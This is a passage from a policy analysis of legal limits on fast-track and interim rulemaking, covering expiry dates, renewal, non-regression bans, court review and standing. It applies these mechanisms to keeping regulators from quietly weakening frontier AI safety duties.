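An American interim final rule stays in force until the agency replaces it, and often the agency never does. Michael Asimow, a law professor who studied these rules for ACUS, sampled rules from 1989, 1991 and 1994 and found that agencies had not finalised 42 to 53 percent of them three years later. Many were routine aircraft safety orders, and Seidenfeld calculates that the share without them is about 27 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2020 analysis found that agencies never finalised 69 percent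 of interim final rules under President Obama and 82 percent in President Trump's first term.

An expiry date reverses the default, because the old rule returns if the agency does nothing. Several American laws already set one.

| Type of rule | How long it lasts | What the agency can do next |
|---|---|---|
| California emergency regulations | 180 days | Renew twice, for 90 days each time |
| New York emergency rules | 90 days | Renew for 60 days at a time, without limit |
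| Federal emergency listings of endangered species | 240 days | Finalise the listing before it lapses |
| Federal temporary tax regulations | 3 years | Finalise the regulation before it lapses |

The tax law also requires the government to publish each temporary regulation as a proposal, according to OpenJurist's *26 USC 7805*. The ordinary procedure therefore starts the day the temporary rule appears.

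California's version is the most complete. A separate state office, the Office of Administrative Law (OAL), reviews each emergency regulation within ten days. According to OAL's *What is the emergency rulemaking process?*, the issuing agency must give specific facts that show an emergency, and convenience or speculation is not enough. If the agency knew of the problem early enough to use the ordinary procedure, it must explain why it didn't. The public normally has five days to comment. The agency can make the regulation permanent only by completing ordinary rulemaking while the regulation is in force, so it has about a year at most.

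### How renewal defeats an expiry date

An emergency rule in New York initially lasts half as long as one in California, but agencies can keep renewing it. In 2017, state appeals courts rejected the labour department's view that home care aides on 24-hour shifts could be paid for as few as 13 hours. The department responded in October with an emergency rule that let employers exclude sleep and meal breaks from paid hours. It reissued the rule in January, April and June 2018, each time as the previous version expired.

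Five aides and two workers' organisations sued, and a trial judge in the Supreme Court of New York annulled all four rules in *Staff v. Reardon* (2018). The department had argued that the home care industry might collapse, but the judge found no facts in the record to support an emergency. The department had also known about the dispute since 2011. By the time of the ruling, the department had kept emergency rules in force for nearly a year despite the 90-day limit, and had issued a fifth.

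In New York, an agency must publish an ordinary proposal before the first renewal and submit an assessment of public comments with each later one. These conditions require the agency to start the ordinary procedure but not to finish it. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the state administrative procedure act*, a January 2025 bill, would require both houses to approve every renewal and would cut each one to 30 days.

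The EU's Court of Justice used a different test for border checks. EU law at the time let a country reintroduce checks at its borders with other member states for up to six months in response to a serious threat. Austria had renewed its checks every six months since November 2017, according to European Sources Online. A traveller challenged the checks after being fined €36 for refusing to show a passport.

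In April 2022 the Court held that a country could start another six months of border checks only in response to a new threat, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice sets limits on possibilities for Member States*. The Court's adviser had disagreed in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Cases C-368/20 and C-369/20* (2021), which would have allowed longer checks against a persistent threat, under strict conditions. That is reasonable for borders, since a threat can last longer than six months. It is less convincing for an emergency rule, because the regulator can use those months to complete the ordinary procedure. EU legislators have since allowed longer border checks, which shows that lawmakers can later relax a time limit.

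### How long the period should be

Seidenfeld wants courts to require an expiry date in every interim rule but opposes a standard period, because some rules take longer to analyse than others. The agency would propose the shortest period it needed and justify it, perhaps by citing how long similar rules had taken. It could extend the period only for an emergency that it had not known about and that everyone would agree was more important.

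Asimow decided against recommending expiry dates because he expected serious practical problems. Agencies might waste staff time on minor rules, rush their final decisions, or let good rules lapse. Seidenfeld replies that agencies are already supposed to spend that time on any permanent rule under the Administrative Procedure Act. He would also allow people to sue an agency for letting a rule lapse, so that the agency could not avoid scrutiny by doing nothing.

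For frontier AI, a fixed maximum seems safer than a period the regulator chooses. Suppose a developer releases a model every four months. An emergency rule suspending the developer's duty to publish risk summaries could exempt about three models if it lasted 360 days, as California's emergency rules can, but no more than one if it lasted 90. A regulator that had prepared could complete the ordinary procedure within 90 days.

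An expiry date is least useful against a short postponement. If a regulator used a rule that expires after 90 days to postpone a report by 80 days, the postponement would end before the rule expired. Lawmakers could make urgent postponements expire much sooner, such as after 30 days.

Urgent rules that protect people would lapse too. If a regulator ordered developers to fix a dangerous fault but lacked the staff to finish the permanent rule in time, developers could go back to the faulty controls. Letting rules that add protection last longer would reduce this risk, but it would also bind developers for longer to duties on which nobody had consulted them.

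### Bans on weakening

France made non-regression a principle of its environmental law in August 2016. Under the statutory definition, quoted by the law firm DS Avocats (2020), legal protection of the environment may only undergo "constant improvement" in light of current scientific and technical knowledge. The principle binds ministers but not Parliament, which can override it by passing another law.

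From 2021, a developer in France who wanted to create an artificial lake in a wetland had to show that the benefits outweighed the loss of habitat, that no better alternative existed, and that the project would reduce and offset the damage. In July 2024 the ecology minister dropped these conditions for lakes that took up less than a hectare of wetland. Environmental groups sued, and the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, annulled the change.

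The judges looked at how many projects would be exempt. A government inventory showed that most bodies of water in France cover less than a hectare. The judges also found that even small wetlands filter water, store carbon and shelter wildlife. Finally, they checked whether other laws offered equivalent protection and found gaps. A court could review a higher compute threshold the same way, by asking how many models it would exempt, how dangerous those models were, and which other duties would still apply to them.

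Hungary's constitutional ban on weakening environmental protection also binds the legislature. According to Sulyok (2023), lawmakers may weaken protection only when this is strictly necessary to protect another human right or constitutional aim, and only in proportion to that aim.

A ban that Parliament can override doesn't stop a country from loosening its rules openly. Avosetta (2026), a report by environmental lawyers, describes relaxed standards in France and only a few advances, often modest ones. But ministers there must at least ask Parliament for some changes they could once have made alone.

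### Non-regression in trade and investment treaties

Countries also promise one another not to lower their standards. *An International Law Principle of Non-Regression from Environmental Protections* (Mitchell and Munro, 2023) reports that more than 150 countries have accepted such a clause in at least one investment agreement. The model was the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1992, under which a country "should not" relax environmental measures to encourage investment. Its successor uses "shall not", and governments can enforce that promise through binding dispute settlement.

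A complainant usually has to prove that a country weakened an environmental law and that it did so to encourage investment. When Ontario repealed its emissions trading scheme, it said it wanted to create jobs and let businesses grow, so the link to investment was clear. Spain cut its support for renewable energy during an economic crisis to avoid defaulting on its debt. The cuts might eventually have made Spain more attractive to investors, but the link is much weaker.

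When Mitchell and Munro wrote, no investor had yet based a claim directly on one of these clauses. Tribunals had issued more than two dozen awards over cuts to renewable energy schemes in Spain, Italy and the Czech Republic, but under other treaty provisions. Mitchell and Munro warn that the clauses often leave unclear how to measure a loss of protection or weigh it against other legitimate aims. A government might therefore have to pay compensation for a reasonable change.

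A similar promise about AI would address the temptation to loosen rules, since governments compete to attract AI companies and their data centres. But the investment condition would be easy to avoid. A government could say that it loosened a duty for the sake of clarity, as New York's governor did, and a complainant would have to prove otherwise. And where investors can sue, the claimants would be companies that had lost money, such as a foreign-owned auditing firm, rather than the people the duty protected.

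### Limiting the fast track to equal or stronger protection

A milder limit would let officials weaken a rule only through the ordinary procedure and reserve fast tracks for changes that kept or raised protection. France has used a limit of this kind when simplifying its laws. According to InforMEA's *Association France Nature Environnement*, a 2004 law let the government repeal certain environmental provisions by order if they had become obsolete or redundant. Campaigners challenged one repeal as exceeding that power.

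The difficult cases are those where a better rule covers fewer models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law covers the 40 models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fourteen models on the market have a dangerous capability. Ten of these are above the threshold, and the other four fall below it because developers trained them more efficiently. The regulator wants to replace the threshold with a capability test.

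| | Compute threshold | Capability test | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 40 | 16 | 44 |
| Dangerous models covered, out of 14 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

The new test would cover 60 percent fewer models but three more of the dangerous ones. It would also release 28 models from their duties, one of them dangerous. A regulator could fairly call this an improvement, but a strict ban on weakening might forbid it. The French definition leaves some room for such a change because it refers to current scientific knowledge, but a court that counted exempted models as the Conseil d'État counted lakes might well reject it.

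The regulator could solve most of the problem by splitting the amendment. The capability test only adds duties, so it could use the fast track. Removing the compute threshold would release 28 models from their duties, so it would need the ordinary procedure. In the meantime, the law would cover all 14 dangerous models, but the developers of 27 less dangerous models would have to keep paying for evaluations for some months.

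In practice the regulator would not know exactly which models were dangerous, and public comments might reveal a dangerous model that the new test had missed. That is a good reason to consult the public before removing the old threshold.

Splitting doesn't work if the old duty itself causes harm, for example because a required test turns out to be unsafe to run. The regulator would have to suspend that test at once, so the law should allow urgent weakening in such cases. The weakening should expire early, and the regulator should need new evidence to renew it.

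### How closely American courts look

The Congressional Research Service describes three ways federal courts have reviewed an agency's finding of good cause. Some courts decide the whole question for themselves. Others ask only whether the agency's finding was reasonable and reasonably explained. A third group decides the legal questions itself but defers to the agency on the facts.

The Attorney General issued an interim rule applying a national sex-offender registration duty to people who committed their offences before the law creating it took effect. Of the eight federal appeals courts whose rulings Seidenfeld lists, six rejected the claim of good cause and two accepted it. The Sixth Circuit decided the question for itself and rejected the claim. The Fifth and Eleventh Circuits both used the more deferential approach, but only the Eleventh accepted the claim, so the choice of approach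 didn't settle the outcome. The Congressional Research Service also doubts that the choice has mattered much, because courts generally agree that the good-cause exception is narrow.

The Supreme Court probably ended the disagreement when it told judges, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), to interpret statutes independently while still deferring to agencies on facts and policy. In a case about AI, a judge would decide what "impracticable" means but would give more weight to the regulator's view of whether developers could finish their tests in time. Challengers would therefore need good technical evidence as well as a good legal argument.

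### Annulling a rule or leaving it in place

A court that finds no good cause must "set aside" the rule unless the mistake was harmless. Judges widely hold that a complete failure to take comments is not harmless if there is any doubt about whether comments would have mattered. They then usually annul the rule, but occasionally return it to the agency and leave it in force while the agency corrects the mistake. To decide, they weigh how serious the mistake is against the disruption annulment would cause. Even courts that leave rules in force despite other mistakes tend to annul rules issued without any chance to comment.

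Courts can also annul part of a rule. In February 2026 the Justice Department issued an interim rule that it called procedural and said would "streamline" immigration appeals. As Hart-Curran and Kranz report, a federal court found that parts of the rule would cause many people to lose their appeals as a matter of course. The court annulled the parts that fell outside the exceptions, and the government has appealed.

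If a court finds that an agency weakened a safety duty unlawfully, annulling the change normally restores the old duty. If the court instead leaves the weaker rule in force, the agency keeps the rule it wanted and has little reason to correct the error quickly. A developer that had dismissed its testing staff might need time to comply again, but the court could allow for that by delaying the annulment for a month or two.

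### Keeping the case alive

An agency can still avoid a ruling on good cause by issuing a final rule first, as EPA did with its methane deadlines. A bill in Congress, the Regulatory Accountability Act, would make interim rules expire after 180 days unless the agency had begun ordinary rulemaking, according to the Congressional Research Service. This would stop agencies from leaving interim rules in place without starting ordinary rulemaking, but it would not affect an agency that moved as fast as EPA did.

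Congress can't order courts to decide moot cases, because the Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes. But it could give a ruling on the interim period practical consequences. Suppose a regulator suspended the duty to publish risk summaries, a developer released three models without them, and the regulator then finalised the suspension. A statute could require the developer to publish the three missing summaries if a court found that the interim rule had lacked good cause. The dispute would then probably remain live, and the public would regain some of the lost protection. Developers could reasonably object to fines for following a rule that was in force at the time, so the statute should require only the missing work.

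A deadline for judges would also help, such as requiring a ruling on good cause within 60 days. Seidenfeld would have courts review the final rule with less deference than usual, in case the interim rule biased the agency. He doubts that annulling a final rule merely because of how it began would achieve much, since the agency would most likely readopt it or drop the matter.

### Who could sue

Whoever brings the case must have standing, which in federal court means showing a concrete injury that the rule caused and a ruling could remedy. The home care aides in New York could point to lost pay, and the traveller in Austria to a €36 fine. When an AI duty is weakened, nobody is fined, and the main injury is a slightly higher risk of disaster for everyone, which courts may consider too general or speculative.

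If Congress gave a federal agency frontier AI obligations to administer and the agency weakened them, several groups might still have standing:

- Rival developers that had paid to comply could show a competitive loss, as the engine makers did in *Mack Trucks*.
- Companies or researchers that relied on published risk summaries could argue that they had lost information the law entitled them to. The Supreme Court accepted a claim of this kind from voters in 1998.
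- A state might show that it would have to spend more on responding to incidents.
- Independent evaluators could show lost contracts, but a court might decide that the law was not meant to protect their business.

A campaign group would have more trouble establishing standing, because the Supreme Court held in 2024 that an organisation can't gain it merely by spending money to oppose what the government has done. Lawmakers could help by giving named users, such as hospitals that deploy a model, an express right to its safety information. This would work better for publication duties than for confidential incident reports, which only the regulator sees.

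### What European courts can review

The EU's Court of Justice doesn't annul a law merely because the Commission skipped the impact assessment. In 2019 it rejected a Czech challenge to stricter gun rules, which the Commission had proposed without an assessment after terrorist attacks. The judges held that legislators could do without an assessment in a particular situation if they had enough other information to judge whether the measure was proportionate.

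The missing assessment can still matter as evidence. In 2024 the Court annulled a duty on road hauliers to bring their lorries back to base every eight weeks. The Commission had not proposed it, and Parliament and the Council could not show that they had enough information to judge its effects when they adopted it. Some of the AI omnibus's changes, such as the new treatment of machinery, also entered the text during negotiations. But the hauliers' case concerned a new duty, and it would be harder to argue that relieving companies of one was disproportionate.

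Member governments can bring such a case directly, but only within about two months of publication, so it is too late to challenge the AI omnibus this way. Other people usually have to raise the point in a national court, which can refer it to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The traveller in Austria was able to do this because they had a fine to contest.

European courts can be stricter when a binding law requires the preparatory step. In 2015 the Conseil d'État partly annulled a French decree on environmental assessment because the authorities meant to review plans lacked independence. Agence Europe's *Effects of invalidated national act can be temporarily kept in place* (2016) reports that the Court of Justice let the French court keep the decree in force temporarily, under certain conditions. Annulling it at once could have left a gap in environmental protection. If the AI Act itself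 required an impact assessment before the Commission raised the compute threshold, a court could annul an increase made without one.

### What the limits could cost

A rule that officials can't easily loosen may stay in force even after it is widely known to be wrong. Lawmakers who expect this may start with weaker rules. That would be a serious problem for frontier AI, where it makes sense to adopt a strict duty early and relax it if the evidence allows. A limit on fast tracks avoids most of this problem because officials can still loosen the rule through the ordinary procedure.

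Bans on weakening also restrict what later majorities can do. A new government that won an election by promising lighter regulation has a fair claim to deliver it. Under the French principle it still can, since Parliament can always pass another law, but under Hungary's, judges make the final decision. A constitutional ban is hard to justify for AI rules that are less than two years old, when their effects are still largely unknown.

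Agencies can also use court review to get rid of a rule. In November 2025, EPA told the D.C. Circuit that its 2024 soot standard was unlawful and asked the judges to annul it, which would eliminate the standard without any rulemaking. The request was still pending when Hart-Curran and Kranz wrote in June 2026, and courts had recently refused similar requests from EPA and the Securities and Exchange Commission. A judge who receives such a request could let the rule's supporters defend it and decide the case on its merits.

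The strictest limits may also push officials towards guidance and promises not to enforce, which may be hard to challenge in court. Lawmakers could specify that following guidance is no defence if the guidance allows less than the rule requires. This would be harsh on a company that trusted official advice, but a court could waive the fine and still order the company to do the missing tests.
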